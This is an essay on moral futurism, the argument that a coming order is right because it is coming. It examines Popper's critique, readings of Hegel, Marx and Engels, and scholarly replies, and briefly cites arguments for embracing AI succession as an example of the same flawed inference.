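# Moral futurism: the argument that the coming order is right because it is coming

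## What moral futurism is and the four arguments it covers

Moral futurism is the view that whatever will prevail is right because it will prevail. The name comes from Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), a two-volume study of the philosophical roots of totalitarianism, and Popper meant it as a criticism. Few people would call themselves moral futurists, but many more have argued that we ought to favour a law, a revolution or a machine because it is coming. To reach that conclusion, they need moral futurism or some other premise.

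The gap is easiest to see in a small case. A parliament is considering a bill that would oblige every adult to carry an identity card. The governing party has the votes, the opposition's own managers admit it, and a newspaper columnist tells the remaining objectors that the cards are coming and they should accept them. Written out, the argument is:

- Premise: the identity-card law will pass.
- Conclusion: you ought to approve of the identity-card law.

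The premise is a prediction, and the conclusion is a value judgement. The prediction doesn't cover whether the cards would reduce fraud, what they would cost, or which officials could demand to see one, all of which people would normally consider before approving of such a law. By "accept", the columnist may only mean that the objectors should stop campaigning, in which case the conclusion is advice about what to do. Someone can get the prediction right and still get the judgement or the advice wrong, and even a bitter opponent of the cards may predict the vote accurately.

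Some writers make the same kind of argument about AI succession, in which AI systems replace humans as the dominant or only intelligent beings on Earth. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, for example, has urged people to embrace this change.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the missing step in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morals would make claims for some time about what is the case and then move, without explanation, to claims about what ought to be. Most philosophers have concluded from this that premises purely about what is, was or will be cannot by themselves imply what anyone ought to do or approve. Facts can still count as reasons. The fact that a bridge is about to fall is an excellent reason to close it, but only because everyone in the conversation already accepts that one ought to keep people from drowning. The columnist's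 forecast comes with no such premise, and the fact that it concerns the future does not supply one.

Popper called his version of this view critical dualism. It holds that nobody can deduce a norm or a decision from facts alone. *Making Sense of Critical Dualism*, a study of the doctrine, ranks it among the most important parts of his thinking about history and politics, though far from the clearest. In *Utopia and Violence*, an essay from the years after the Second World War, Popper wrote that no amount of knowledge of physics will settle whether it is right to build a plough or an atomic bomb. He also held that the demand for equality before the law rests on a moral decision and stands even if people are not born equal, and he doubted that they are. Some philosophers think facts and norms are less sharply divided, because facts about what a child needs, for example, already give a reason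 to provide it. Anyone who defends moral futurism this way still has to explain why the fact that a side is winning should also give a reason to support it.

### Historicism, moral positivism and moral futurism

Popper, an Austrian who later became a British citizen, came to politics from the philosophy of science. His best-known idea is that scientists should test hypotheses by trying to prove them false, but Christensen, in *Popper on Marx on History*, rates his attack on historicism even higher. Popper wrote *The Open Society* while teaching in New Zealand. He called it and its companion, *The Poverty of Historicism*, his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. A UCL Press chapter on Popper, *The Open Society*, recounts that he kept his criticisms of Marxism to himself until Hitler occupied Austria in March 1938, because he feared weakening Hitler's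 opponents.

Historicism in Popper's sense is the view that history follows discoverable laws or a plot from which we can predict its large-scale future. Quillette's *The Open Society and Its New Enemies* (2025) gives examples ranging from the Apostles awaiting the return of Christ to the Marxists awaiting the collapse of capitalism. Historians and anthropologists generally use the word for the practice of understanding an idea or an institution through the circumstances in which it developed. A historian who traces a country's identity cards back to wartime registration is a historicist in this ordinary sense, even without making any predictions.

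Popper thought it rational to ask how present problems arose. But he objected to the question "Which way are we going?", asked as though people's part in history were already decided and they only had to find out what it was.

Historicism alone does not amount to approval of anything. Plato is a good case, at least as Popper read him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reading: Plato believed that cities decay by a kind of law, from the ideal city down through military rule, oligarchy and democracy to dictatorship. He thought this decay an evil, and he designed the state of the *Republic* to arrest it. So here is a thinker who foretold the course of history, disliked what he foretold and set about preventing it. (Classicists have disputed much in Popper's account of Plato, but the position is a coherent one whoever held it.)

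Popper also thought historicism was false. One of his arguments starts from the fact that human knowledge grows and affects what people do. Nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow, so nobody can predict the course of a society whose future depends on those discoveries. The argument has most force against long-term forecasts about whole civilisations and rather little against a forecast of next week's vote count. How far it applies even to the long term is disputed. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) asked which kinds of prediction remain possible and where Popper's critique goes too far. An opponent of moral futurism need not win that dispute, because even a perfect forecast that something will happen would not show that it is right.

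Moral positivism is the view that the only moral standard is the one that exists or prevails. Popper found this view especially in the German philosopher Hegel. He argued that if the existing order sets the standard, nobody can criticise that order morally, because there is no other standard to judge it by. Espada, a political scientist at the Catholic University of Portugal, calls the doctrine "ethical positivism" and lists it separately from historicism among the enemies of Popper's open society. He is right to separate them, because a moral positivist need not have any opinion about where history is heading.

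Moral futurism applies "might is right" to the future, so that it becomes, in Popper's phrase, "coming might is right". The coming order will supply the standard, so nobody can criticise it, just as nobody can criticise the present order if present might is right. Popper's main reply, that tomorrow's rulers are no better a standard than today's, starts from this likeness.

### Four premises that could fill the gap

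The columnist could repair the argument about identity cards by adding a premise that connects the forecast to the conclusion. There are four plausible candidates, and people who argue from inevitability often leave it unclear which one they mean.

- The standard claim: what will prevail is right because it will prevail. The card law is right because it is going to be the law, and there is nothing further to ask.
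- The direction claim: history tends towards what is good, by a standard that does not depend on who wins. The card law is probably an improvement, because the changes that win out mostly are.
- The evidence claim: what later people will approve is a sign of what is right, though it is not what makes it right. In forty years people will think the cards plain good sense, and they will have seen how the cards worked.
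- The futility claim: nobody can stop a coming change, so nobody should resist it. The objectors have lost and should spend their evenings on something else.

Only the standard claim is moral futurism proper, and only it makes the outcome itself the source of rightness. Its problem is moral and logical, so better forecasting does not help. Suppose that on Tuesday the party managers count a majority of three for the card law, and on Wednesday four members change sides and defeat it. Someone who held the standard claim and called the law just on Tuesday now has to say they were wrong about its justice only because they had misjudged four politicians, even though the text of the bill is the same. Hegel and Marx had much longer-term outcomes in mind than a single vote, but a longer wait does not obviously change the structure of the claim.

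The direction claim is more modest and more common. First Things' *The Idea of Moral Progress* describes being modern as believing that history is "getting somewhere", and it distinguishes progress from mere change. Calling a change progress requires a standard by which some changes would count as decline, and the standard claim removes any such standard. If "good" just means "what wins", then "history tends towards the good" means only that history tends towards whatever wins.

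Whether history tends towards the good is partly a question of fact, and the record is mixed. Popper denied that there is any law of progress. He quoted the historian H. A. L. Fisher, who thought progress was a plain fact of history but not a law of nature, because one generation can lose the ground that another gained. Popper suggested that a history of progress towards freedom, which included the fight against slavery, and a history of oppression, which included the impact of white people on other races, could both be true. Even if history steadily improved overall, a particular change could still be for the worse. The United States wrote a ban on alcohol into its constitution in 1919 and removed it in 1933. Anyone who argued in 1918 that the ban must be an advance because it was coming would have had to say the same of its repeal fifteen years later.

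Prohibition is also a problem for the evidence claim, because it shows that predicting a law will pass is different from predicting that people will still approve of it after living with it. The columnist has offered support only for the first prediction. Even if both are correct, it is unclear how far to trust the approval of future people. People forty years from now may approve of identity cards because they have watched fraud decline. They may equally approve because they grew up with the cards and never thought about them, or because the officials who benefit also wrote the schoolbooks. Critical Rationalism's *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013) reports that Popper, in his 1962 addendum to *The Open Society*, wrote that likes and dislikes are themselves facts that one can evaluate like any others. This must also apply to the likes and dislikes of people who do not exist yet.

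A person who accepts the evidence claim can reject the standard claim, and almost has to. A barometer is evidence of the weather because its reading is separate from the weather, which is also why it can be wrong. Later generations can likewise be evidence of what is right only if they could be wrong about it, and under the standard claim the generation that prevails cannot be wrong. A person can also accept the evidence claim and reject the direction claim. They might trust later people to judge well and still expect events to go badly, in which case they would expect their descendants to look back with horror on the identity-card law and much else.

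The futility claim is that nobody can stop the law, which carries no verdict on whether the law is right. The minister who drafted the bill and the objector who loathes it can both believe it. The objections to it are practical. Evidence that a law will pass doesn't show that it will pass whatever anybody does. It may pass partly because its opponents read the columnist and gave up. Popper noticed, in discussing Marxism, that confident faith in a coming order can help bring it about, so even a successful prediction is weaker support for the theory behind it than it looks. He also thought the most famous futility claim of the nineteenth century had failed. Marx held that competition forced capitalists to keep workers in misery, so nobody could reform capitalism and workers could only destroy it. Popper pointed out that by the 1940s working hours and child labour had declined, and democratic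 governments had learned to intervene in the economy in ways Marx never considered.

Some changes are unstoppable, or nearly so, but resisting them can still be useful. Objectors who cannot defeat the card law might still get a delay, an amendment that limits which officials may demand a card, or a recorded vote that a later parliament can cite when it reconsiders the law. When none of these is possible, the futility claim has some force as advice about effort. An objector with one free evening a week has good reason to spend it where it might change something, but she can still think the card law is bad.

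## Hegel and Marx on history as the source of moral standards

Popper traced moral positivism and moral futurism back to Hegel and Marx, and he could cite passages from both, though neither ever wrote that whatever wins is right. Both men denied that anyone can judge an age by a standard independent of history, and both gave special authority to what history brings next. Hegel explained his reasons at length. Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels adopted several of them and added a forecast, which Hegel had declined to make.

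### Hegel on the court of world history

Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel (1770–1831) was a professor in Berlin when he published his theory of law and the state. Hegel, in the Preface to his *Philosophy of Right* (1820), warned readers not to expect a plan for a better state. He wrote that philosophy has the task of understanding what is, and that a philosopher can no more get beyond his own world than he can jump over Rhodes. Philosophy also comes too late to give instructions, because people only understand a form of life once it has grown old. (Hence his line about the owl of Minerva, the Roman goddess of wisdom, which flies at dusk.)

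A citizen who wants to judge his country's laws needs a standard, and Hegel thought poorly of the obvious sources. The citizen could consult his heart, as Hegel's rival Jakob Fries recommended. But then the only test is sincerity, and even the most criminal principles pass if someone is convinced of them. Walter Kaufmann (1959), in *The Hegel Myth and Its Method*, connects Hegel's distrust of conscience with the case of a student who murdered the writer August von Kotzebue in 1819, sincerely believing him to be a Russian spy. The citizen could also derive a constitution from pure principle and ignore every existing institution. In the main text of the *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel held that the French revolutionaries had tried this, and that it ended in terror because they had only abstractions to work from.

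In Hegel's view, citizens must take their moral standards from the law, religion and custom they grew up with. He believed that reason was already present in these, and that the philosopher's job was to find it there. In his lectures on the *Philosophy of History*, he told students that nobody can skip over the spirit of his people any more than he can skip over the earth.

The difficulty is that each people has its own customs to appeal to, so it is unclear who can judge between two states at war. Hegel thought an alliance of states couldn't, because it is only a larger party to the same disputes. He concluded that the one absolute judge is mind (*Geist*, also translated as "spirit") as it develops in world history. *Geist* covers everything people create by thinking and acting together, including law, art, religion and philosophy. In section 340, Hegel borrows the poet Friedrich Schiller's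 line that the history of the world is the world's court of judgement.

Hegel's view of world history as a court is harsh on the peoples who lose. In section 345 of the Philosophy of Right, he grants that justice and virtue, guilt and innocence have their place in ordinary life, but he places world history "above the point of view from which these things matter". He holds that each stage of history has an absolute right while it lasts, and that one people embodies each stage. In section 347 he writes that against this people the others are "without rights" and no longer count. In section 351 he allows a civilised nation to treat the independence of "barbarians" as a formality.

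All of this sounds like "might is right", and Hegel anticipated the objection. In section 342 he denies that world history is "the verdict of mere might". He sees history as a court that applies a law, and that law is freedom. His lectures describe history as progress in the consciousness of freedom. Hegel claimed that people in the ancient East knew only that one man, the despot, is free. The Greeks and Romans knew that some are free, which is why they could keep slaves with a good conscience. In his account, the Germanic peoples learned through Christianity that everyone is free simply as a human being, although they took many centuries to apply the idea to their laws. This is crude as world history, and Kaufmann himself points out that Hegel squeezed many civilisations into a single track leading to his own. But it does contain a standard that a reader can use to explain why one stage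 is better than another.

Hegel called history a slaughter-bench on which the happiness of peoples had been sacrificed, and asked what the sacrifices were for. His answer depends on what he called the cunning of reason. People act out of ambition, greed and fear, and bring about something larger that they never intended. Caesar fought to save his own position, but his victory ended the Roman republic. Hegel held that its end was necessary at that point in history. In his account, men like Caesar, driven by their passions, fight and suffer the losses, while the idea of freedom stays in the background, "untouched and uninjured".

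Put together, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

- Institutions are right in so far as people are free in them and know that they are free.
- History is the process through which people become free and come to know it.
- So whoever carries that process forward has right on their side against whoever they replace.

Hegel's reading of Plato shows how he used history as a moral standard. In his account, as in Popper's, Plato sees something new entering Greek life and tries to hold it back. For Hegel, though, it is a deeper principle, the freedom of the individual person, and Plato damages it by resisting. Hegel sides with what was coming, and gives as his reason that it was freer than what it replaced.

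### Popper's reading and Kaufmann's reply

Popper took Hegel to hold that "what is, is good", and that the Prussian state was particularly good. The main evidence is Hegel's statement in the Preface to the *Philosophy of Right* that what is rational is actual, and what is actual is rational. Robert Stern (2006), in *Hegel's Doppelsatz*, calls this the conservative reading. On this reading, everything good already exists, so nobody has grounds to criticize existing arrangements or any reason to improve them.

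The standard reply is that Hegel uses "actual" as a technical term. Kaufmann explains it with an acorn, which is real in the ordinary sense but not actual in Hegel's, because it has not yet become what it is its nature to become. A state can likewise exist, collect taxes and execute people without being actual. Hegel made the distinction himself in section 6 of the 1830 edition of his *Encyclopaedia*, a summary of his whole system. He complained that his critics could have asked what he meant by actuality, since he had separated it from accident and from mere existence in an elaborate work on logic.

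Much other evidence suggests that Hegel did not think existing institutions were right because they existed. In a footnote to the Preface he contrasts laws of nature, which are valid because they exist, with laws of right, where "a thing is not valid because it is". Kaufmann quotes him as saying that a law may fit a country's circumstances and existing institutions perfectly and still be irrational and illegitimate. Hegel condemned slavery and serfdom without qualification. He wanted trial by jury and a parliament that debated in public, and Prussia had neither.

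Hegel's attack on Karl Ludwig von Haller is the best evidence that he did not believe success settles what is right. Haller was a conservative who taught that the mightier rule, must rule and always will rule by God's eternal ordinance. Hegel replied that Haller had confused the might of justice with "the irrational power of brute force". He added that, on Haller's principles, the vulture is right to tear the lamb and a crooked lawyer is right to ruin his clients.

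Kaufmann also accused Popper of bad scholarship. He objected to Popper's "quilt quotations", which stitch together sentences from different places, even different books, inside one pair of quotation marks. The first joins eight fragments, all of which, according to Kaufmann, come from students' notes rather than anything Hegel published. Popper relied largely on a small student anthology that leaves out section 6. He also quoted the notorious line that the state is "the march of God through the world", which Kaufmann calls a gross mistranslation. Kaufmann says the German means only that it is God's way with the world that there should be a state. This line also comes from lecture notes, and a widely used English translation renders it much as Popper did.

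Popper treated Hegel as the link between Plato and modern totalitarianism, but Kaufmann found that Nazi writers seldom cited Hegel, and usually disapproved of him when they did. Alfred Rosenberg, the party's official philosopher, mentioned Hegel twice in his main book and denounced him both times. Popper also counted Fries among the better men Hegel had attacked. But in 1816 Fries published a pamphlet calling for the extermination of Jewry, whereas Hegel insisted that Jews should have civil rights because they are human beings.

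So little of Popper's portrait of Hegel holds up. Stern reports that by 2006 almost no Hegel scholars supported the conservative reading of the famous sentence. He doubts that the sentence makes a moral judgement either way, and reads it as a claim about method, that reason is the right way to investigate what is actual. If he is right, neither side should rely on it, and the case for or against Hegel has to rest on the sections about world history.

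Popper does better on that point. Kaufmann defends Hegel by saying that, for him, things succeed because they are good, not that success makes them good. This is the difference between the direction claim and the standard claim, and it clears Hegel of the standard claim, but it doesn't make his view harmless. If things succeed because they are good, then success is at least a sign of goodness, and an observer who only knows who won can still conclude that the right side won. Shlomo Avineri, in *Hegel's Theory of the Modern State*, mentions a British commentator in the Second World War who credited Hegel with the view that "might indicates right". That summarises sections 345 and 347 more accurately than "might is right", though the distinction would have made little difference to the conquered peoples.

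The argument then depends on how closely Hegel ties winning to being good. Kaufmann describes Hegel's position as a religious faith that freedom must triumph "in the long run, somewhere, somehow". A connection that loose can't justify any particular conqueror. But Hegel sometimes drew it much tighter. He wrote that a people can only die a violent death once it is already dead in itself, and gave as an example the old constitution of the German Empire, which collapsed in 1806. The diagnosis is plausible for that constitution, but as a general rule it implies that every destroyed people deserved it, because the destruction is taken as proof that the people was already dead. Hegel offers no way to discover that a freer people lost to a less free one through bad luck or inferior artillery. Popper's complaint survives here because, although Hegel has a standard apart from success, he never lets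 it overrule the result on the largest questions.

Some writers who otherwise sided with Hegel also lend some support to Popper's suspicion about his politics. In *Reason and Revolution*, Herbert Marcuse (1941) called Hegel the official ideological spokesman of the Prussian state, although Kaufmann quotes the same book to show how little use fascists could have made of Hegel. In the Preface to the *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel himself wrote that philosophy should be employed only in the service of the state, and that it was unsurprising if the government now took an interest in bad philosophers.

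Hegel did not tell anyone to join the winning side. Kaufmann points out that Hegel made no predictions of the kind Popper counted as historicism. Apart from calling America "the land of the future," Hegel ended his lectures at the stage consciousness had reached by his own time. A person can learn from Hegel which forces are rational only after the struggle between them is over, when there is no longer a side to choose.

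### Marx and Engels on the class that holds the future

In *Ludwig Feuerbach and the End of Classical German Philosophy* (1886), Engels recalled Hegel's sentence about the rational and the actual, which Stern notes he misquoted. Engels wrote that narrow-minded governments had been grateful for the sentence, but he thought they had misunderstood it. In 1789 the French monarchy still stood but had lost its necessity, so by Hegel's own principles the Revolution was "real" and the monarchy no longer was. Engels concluded that whatever is real today will in time lose its right to exist, and something more viable will replace it. Read this way, the sentence favours the successor to the existing order. Anyone who could identify that successor early could take its side in advance, and Marx and Engels thought they had identified it.

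Karl Marx (1818–1883) held that societies change when their productive powers outgrow their forms of ownership, and that these changes happen through struggle between classes. In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), he and Engels wrote that as this struggle nears its decisive point, a small part of the ruling class breaks away and joins "the class that holds the future in its hands". They added that some of these deserters have come to understand the historical movement as a whole. This description fits Engels, whose father owned cotton mills.

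Suppose a mill owner's son, like Engels, reads the Communist Manifesto in 1848 and changes sides because of something he has understood, which the pamphlet leaves open. He may have understood that the workers are going to win, or he may have understood what their victory would bring, which the pamphlet describes as an association where the free development of each person is the condition for the free development of all. If only the prospect of their winning moves him, he is a moral futurist, or possibly just prudent. If he cares about everyone's free development, he has an ordinary moral reason to change sides, and the forecast only adds that his hopes are realistic.

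Marx's moral reason for wanting the new society is harder to find because he refused to state one. *The Civil War in France* (1871) is his defence of the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that held the city for about two months that spring. He wrote that the workers "have no ideals to realize" and have only to set free the elements of a new society with which the old one is already pregnant. By "ideals" he seems to have meant blueprints like those of earlier socialists, which included the layout of the buildings and the daily timetable. In this comparison the workers are like a midwife, who doesn't design the baby but normally wants it to live. The comparison doesn't explain why anyone should want the new society to be born.

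The passage that comes nearest to moral futurism is by Engels. *Anti-Dühring* (1878), his long polemic against the philosopher Eugen Dühring, contains a chapter on whether there are eternal moral truths. Engels found three moralities side by side in the Europe of his day: a Christian-feudal one from the past, the present morality of the bourgeoisie, and the workers' morality of the future. He asked which of them was true, and answered that none was, in the sense of being final. But the one with the most elements "promising permanence" was the one that represents the overthrow of the present, and that was proletarian morality. The inference seems to be:

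- Every morality so far has grown out of the economic conditions of a class.
- No morality is valid for all time.
- Of the moralities now in competition, the workers' is the one that will last.
- So the workers' morality has the best claim on us.

The last step does not follow from the others. It would follow if lasting made a morality better, which is the standard claim. But Engels also suggests another way to rank moralities. A page or so later he says that there has been progress in morality, as in other branches of knowledge, and that a "really human" morality will be possible only when people have overcome classes and even forgotten them. This ranks moralities by how far they serve everyone instead of one class, and the ranking would hold even if the workers lost. The comparison with knowledge suggests a third possibility. A scientific theory that survives later testing is probably nearer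 the truth than its rivals, and Engels may have thought that permanence was similar evidence for a morality. He didn't choose between these, perhaps because he expected all of them to give the same answer.

### Whether Marx makes the standard claim

Scholars have argued about whether Marx thought capitalism was unjust, a narrower question that bears on this one. Much of the argument concerns an example in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). A worker's daily keep costs three shillings, which is the value of six hours' labour. The capitalist pays the worker three shillings for the day, but the worker labours for twelve hours and produces six shillings' worth of new value, so the capitalist keeps three. Marx calls this a piece of good luck for the buyer, but by no means an injustice to the seller.

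Allen Wood, in *The Marxian Critique of Justice* (1972), took the remark at face value. Marx wrote elsewhere in *Capital* that a transaction is just when it corresponds to the prevailing way of producing things, so slavery is unjust under capitalism and wage labour isn't. On Wood's reading, Marx was a kind of moral positivist about the word "justice", and so did not use it to condemn capitalism. He condemned capitalism because it leaves people unfree, stunted and insecure when they no longer need to be. Wood's Marx cannot judge capitalism by the next society's standards of justice either, because such standards apply only to the society that produces them. Communist standards could not show that a Victorian factory was unjust, and neither could feudal ones.

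Ziyad Husami replied in *Marx on Distributive Justice* (1978) that Wood had missed the irony in Marx's remark about good luck. Marx also called the capitalist's surplus robbery and theft. Husami argued that moral norms depend on class as well as on the way of producing things, so workers inside capitalism can judge their employers by their own idea of justice. In the *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), Marx also compared two rules for sharing out goods under communism. Payment according to work would come first, and he listed its defects before turning to distribution according to need. It is hard to call one rule defective compared with another without a standard that applies to both.

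Neither reading by itself makes Marx a moral futurist. On Wood's reading, Marx judges capitalism by freedom and self-development, and he does not derive these values from who will win. On Husami's reading, he judges it by the workers' norms. But employers have norms too, so Marx needs a reason to prefer the workers'. If his only reason is that the workers' norms will prevail, he is deriving his moral standard from who will win. He avoids this if his reason is that workers produce the goods and go without them.

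In *The Moral Legacy of Marxism*, Raymond Geuss (2015) doubts that Marx had the sort of moral theory at issue in this dispute. Marx objected to "moralising", which Geuss defines as passing a moral judgement where it serves no purpose. Marx's target was Karl Heinzen, who thought he could explain the existence of princes by declaring himself against them. According to Geuss, Marx continually criticised the mistake of treating present arrangements, and the concepts that suit them, as eternal. On this view, people can still say that clean water is better than effluent, or even that a whole society does not deserve to survive, but they cannot claim that reason alone dictates such judgements to everyone at all times.

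Geuss illustrates this with a slave in Rome in the first century BC. On Marx's view, telling him that he ought to struggle for the abolition of slavery is as useless as telling him to jump over the moon, because abolition depended on forces that no one controlled. Geuss adds that, as far as anybody knows, not even Spartacus proposed it. The point is sensible as advice to the slave, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody could yet have judged slavery to be wrong. Three centuries earlier, Aristotle reported and then rejected some people's opinion that slavery was contrary to nature and therefore unjust. Those people seem to have seen what was wrong with slavery even though they could not have abolished it.

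Geuss also writes that people can be confident that parts of their moral language will one day be out of date, but they do not know which parts or what will replace them. This is an objection to moral futurism, because people cannot adopt future standards without knowing what they are.

The Polish philosopher Leszek Kolakowski thought Marx must have had a moral standard that does not change with history. Words like "alienation" and "liberation" make sense only if there is some human nature for people to be alienated from, and Marx pictured the last stage of history as the fulfilment of that nature. Kolakowski concludes that, for Marx, not everything is historically determined. This fits an article on British rule in India that Marx wrote for the *New-York Daily Tribune* in 1853. Marx said that England had acted from the vilest interests, but had also been "the unconscious tool of history"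 in bringing about a social revolution that Asia needed. He was applying Hegel's idea of the cunning of reason, with a colonial army in the role Hegel gave to Caesar. Marx welcomed at least part of the result, but he did not call the victors right.

One way to test whether a thinker holds the standard claim is to ask whether they would still call the predicted winner right if it were plainly bad. Marx and Engels come close to considering such a case on the first page of the *Manifesto*, where they say that past class struggles ended either in a new form of society or in the "common ruin of the contending classes". Nothing in their writings suggests that they would have called ruin right if they had expected it. The direction claim is therefore the better reading of Marx and of most of Engels, though Engels's sentence about permanence is an awkward exception.

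The philosopher G. A. Cohen, the best-known analytic defender of Marx's theory of history, explained why the texts are so easy to misread. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), he wrote that classical Marxists believed equality was both inevitable and morally right. Because they were sure it was coming, they spent little time on why it was right. A reader who finds only the forecast may therefore mistake it for the argument. Kolakowski thought that some believers did something worse than misread, and treated the expected future as a licence for any means and any violence, as many Marxists did in the twentieth century.

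### Why strive for what is inevitable?

The *Manifesto* declares the victory of the workers inevitable and then calls on them to unite. The German jurist Rudolf Stammler found this absurd, since nobody founds a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov answered in 1898 that a party to promote an eclipse could arise only in a lunatic asylum, because human action helps cause revolutions but not eclipses.

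Cohen gave the answer its clearest form in *Historical Inevitability and Human Agency in Marxism* (1986). Marx believed the revolution was inevitable because people, being rational, were bound to carry it out once capitalism had failed them and they had the means to replace it. He didn't believe it would happen whatever people did. Similarly, when a full theatre starts to fill with smoke, the audience will inevitably leave, but that gives no member of the audience a reason to stay seated.

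Each person in the theatre escapes by his own efforts, but a new society would benefit even those who took no part in the revolution. A worker can therefore reason that enough others will fight and that he need not risk being shot. The more certain the victory, the less difference his help makes. He may still want to do his fair share or to bring the new society sooner, and in the preface to *Capital* Marx held out the hope of shortening and lessening the birth pangs. But these are reasons only for someone who already wants the new society.

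Cohen's answer defends Marx against Stammler, but it rules out the futurist inference. On his account the revolution is predictable because the workers will have good reasons to make it. The forecast depends on those reasons, so it can't be one of them. If the workers came to think that the new order would be worse than the old, or that an eight-hour day and a pension would be enough, they would not act, and the revolution would no longer be inevitable. The mill owner's son stands to lose by the revolution, and Cohen's account gives him no reason of his own to join the workers. If he knows only that they are going to win, he has a motive for changing sides early, but he still doesn't know whether they deserve his help.

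## Popper's argument that future power is no better a standard than present power

Popper discussed moral futurism in chapter 22 of *The Open Society*, "The Moral Theory of Historicism". He had argued in earlier chapters that Marx's forecast was wrong, and here he asked whether it would tell anyone which side to take even if it were right. His answer applies to anyone who holds the standard claim, so it doesn't depend on his account of Hegel, which Kaufmann found very faulty. It also doesn't depend on how capitalism will end.

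### From the present order to the coming one

Popper begins by objecting that moral positivism makes moral criticism of the existing order impossible. This is slightly too strong. A moral positivist living under a cruel penal code can still criticize a judge for taking a bribe or the king for breaking his coronation oath, because the order's own rules forbid both, but she cannot criticize the code itself.

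Popper then applies the same argument to future power. If the coming order sets the standard of right, no one can criticise that order as wrong. This conclusion is more awkward for a revolutionary than for a conservative. Suppose a revolutionary joined the movement because factory owners work children to exhaustion, and she now reads a reliable forecast that the new government will run labour camps. If she is a moral futurist, the forecast gives her no reason to hesitate, because the camps are right if they belong to the coming order. She can still condemn the factories, but only because they will disappear, not because of what they do to the children.

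Like the test for Marx and Engels, her case keeps the prediction but makes the winner plainly bad. Most people who argue from inevitability would then no longer approve, which means they have been judging the future by some other standard and ought to say what it is. Anyone who still approves is at least consistent, though Popper has made clear what they are agreeing to.

Popper also pointed out that the future has no natural starting date: we can say it starts tomorrow, in a hundred years or in five hundred. In 1648, an Englishman with perfect foresight would have expected a republic the next year, a restored monarchy in 1660, and a monarchy that answered to Parliament after 1689. If the coming order is right, he should have supported the army, the king's exiled son or neither, depending on how far ahead he looked, and moral futurism has no rule for choosing how far.

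The futurist might appeal to the final outcome instead. Popper replied that none of us will live to witness the "ultimate" outcome of present events. There may also be no such outcome except the extinction of humanity, and few people would want to base their morals on that. A futurist could instead say that later dates are better for judging an order, because one that lasts three centuries has survived more trials than one that lasts eleven years. That may be so, but then durability is a sign of some other merit, and the futurist has moved to the evidence claim or the direction claim, to which the argument about dates does not apply.

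Popper makes his best logical point in brackets. He says that people who worship future might, but would never admit that present might is right, forget that "the present is the future of the past". Take a government that came to power in 1920 and fell in 1950. In 1910 it was the coming order, so a futurist would have called it right. By 1930 it was the existing order, and the futurist was looking ahead to its successor. If she says that it was still right in 1930 because it had once been the coming order, she has to approve of every government that ever took power, like the conservatives she despises. Otherwise she has to say that it stopped being right on the day it took office, even though its laws and ministers were the same. She could make rightness relative to a date and say that the government was right for 1910 and wrong for 1930, but then she would have no argument against a conservative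 who prefers his own date.

Futurists have often accused conservatives of cowardice for siding with those in power. Popper thought that conservatives could return the charge, because futurists side with the rulers of tomorrow. His reply shows only that neither side is entitled to boast. The charge also fits some futurists better than others. A journalist who changes parties a month before an election he expects his new party to win may well be currying favour. But it would be odd to call a German worker a coward for handing out banned socialist newspapers in the 1880s, when he was more likely to go to prison than to hold office. The charge also fits badly with Popper's remark about the ultimate outcome, since nobody gains by flattering rulers who will be born after his death.

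Popper explained the appeal of moral futurism as a half-hearted compromise between moral optimism and moral scepticism. The futurist is optimistic enough to think that the right side will win, but too sceptical to trust his own conscience to tell him which side that is, so he waits for the result. Popper added that people find it hard to resist the impulse to be on the winning side, which psychologists have since studied in experiments. He may be right about the motive, but people can hold a correct view from a bad motive, so this part of the chapter is not an argument against moral futurism.

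### History as a judge

Popper thought that people who say "History will be our judge" mean that success will judge. In the book's last chapter he argued that what schools teach as the history of mankind is the history of political power, though historians could also write about art, feeding habits or typhus. He thought this hardly better than treating the history of robbery or of poisoning as the history of mankind. If he is right, appealing to Hegel's court of world history mostly means letting the winners of wars judge.

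In chapter 24, Popper found moral futurism in Arnold Toynbee's comparative history of civilisations, *A Study of History*, which he otherwise admired. Toynbee had written that the verdict of history may turn out to be that Marx's one great positive achievement was to reawaken the Christian social conscience. Popper largely agreed, and had himself compared Marx's effect on the churches to Luther's effect on Rome, though he thought Toynbee had undervalued Marx's idea that the exploited should free themselves instead of waiting for charity. He objected to the phrase "verdict of history" because, he wrote, people have to decide such matters for themselves, and "if we are not able to pass a verdict, neither will history".

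Popper is rather hard on Toynbee here. Many people who use the phrase mean only that historians will know more in a hundred years, when the archives are open and the consequences are clearer. Popper gives no argument here against this evidence claim. His objection works only against someone who thinks the later verdict will itself make something right or wrong.

Popper makes a more damaging criticism of Toynbee in the same pages. Toynbee held that all historical thought is relative to the thinker's own time and place. Popper replied that if this were true of all thought, it would be true of Toynbee's statement too, which might then express only the fashion of its day. If Toynbee is right, the verdict of the next century's historians on Marx will also be relative to their own time and place, and it is hard to see why anyone should defer to it.

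Popper thought that the habit of treating history as a judge came from religion. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, a 1963 essay collection, he wrote that European thinkers had replaced God with Nature, and that Hegel and Marx had then replaced Nature with History. They kept the laws, the plan and the judgement, and sinners against God became "criminals who vainly resist the march of History". The comparison helps explain why it can seem reasonable to claim that the coming order is right because it is coming. Someone who believes in a perfectly good and all-powerful God can trust the outcome of events because God is good. Nobody claims that the class struggle is perfectly good, so that reason no longer applies if the class struggle takes God's place.

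### Whether to accept the morality of the future

A careful Marxist could accept most of this and still defend a more modest position. He might say that his moral opinions come from his upbringing and class, and that he cannot simply set them aside. But he might add that he can learn from social science which morality will replace the present one, and that he would rather take his standards from that morality than from his parents.

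Popper answered that whether to accept the morality of the future just because it is the morality of the future is itself a moral question, which no knowledge of the future can answer. Suppose the Marxist knows everything that will happen up to the year 2500, including every law and every opinion people will hold about those laws. He still has to decide whether to adopt their opinions. He could look up whether people in 2500 will approve of adopting their opinions, and no doubt they will, but then he has to decide whether to accept that opinion too.

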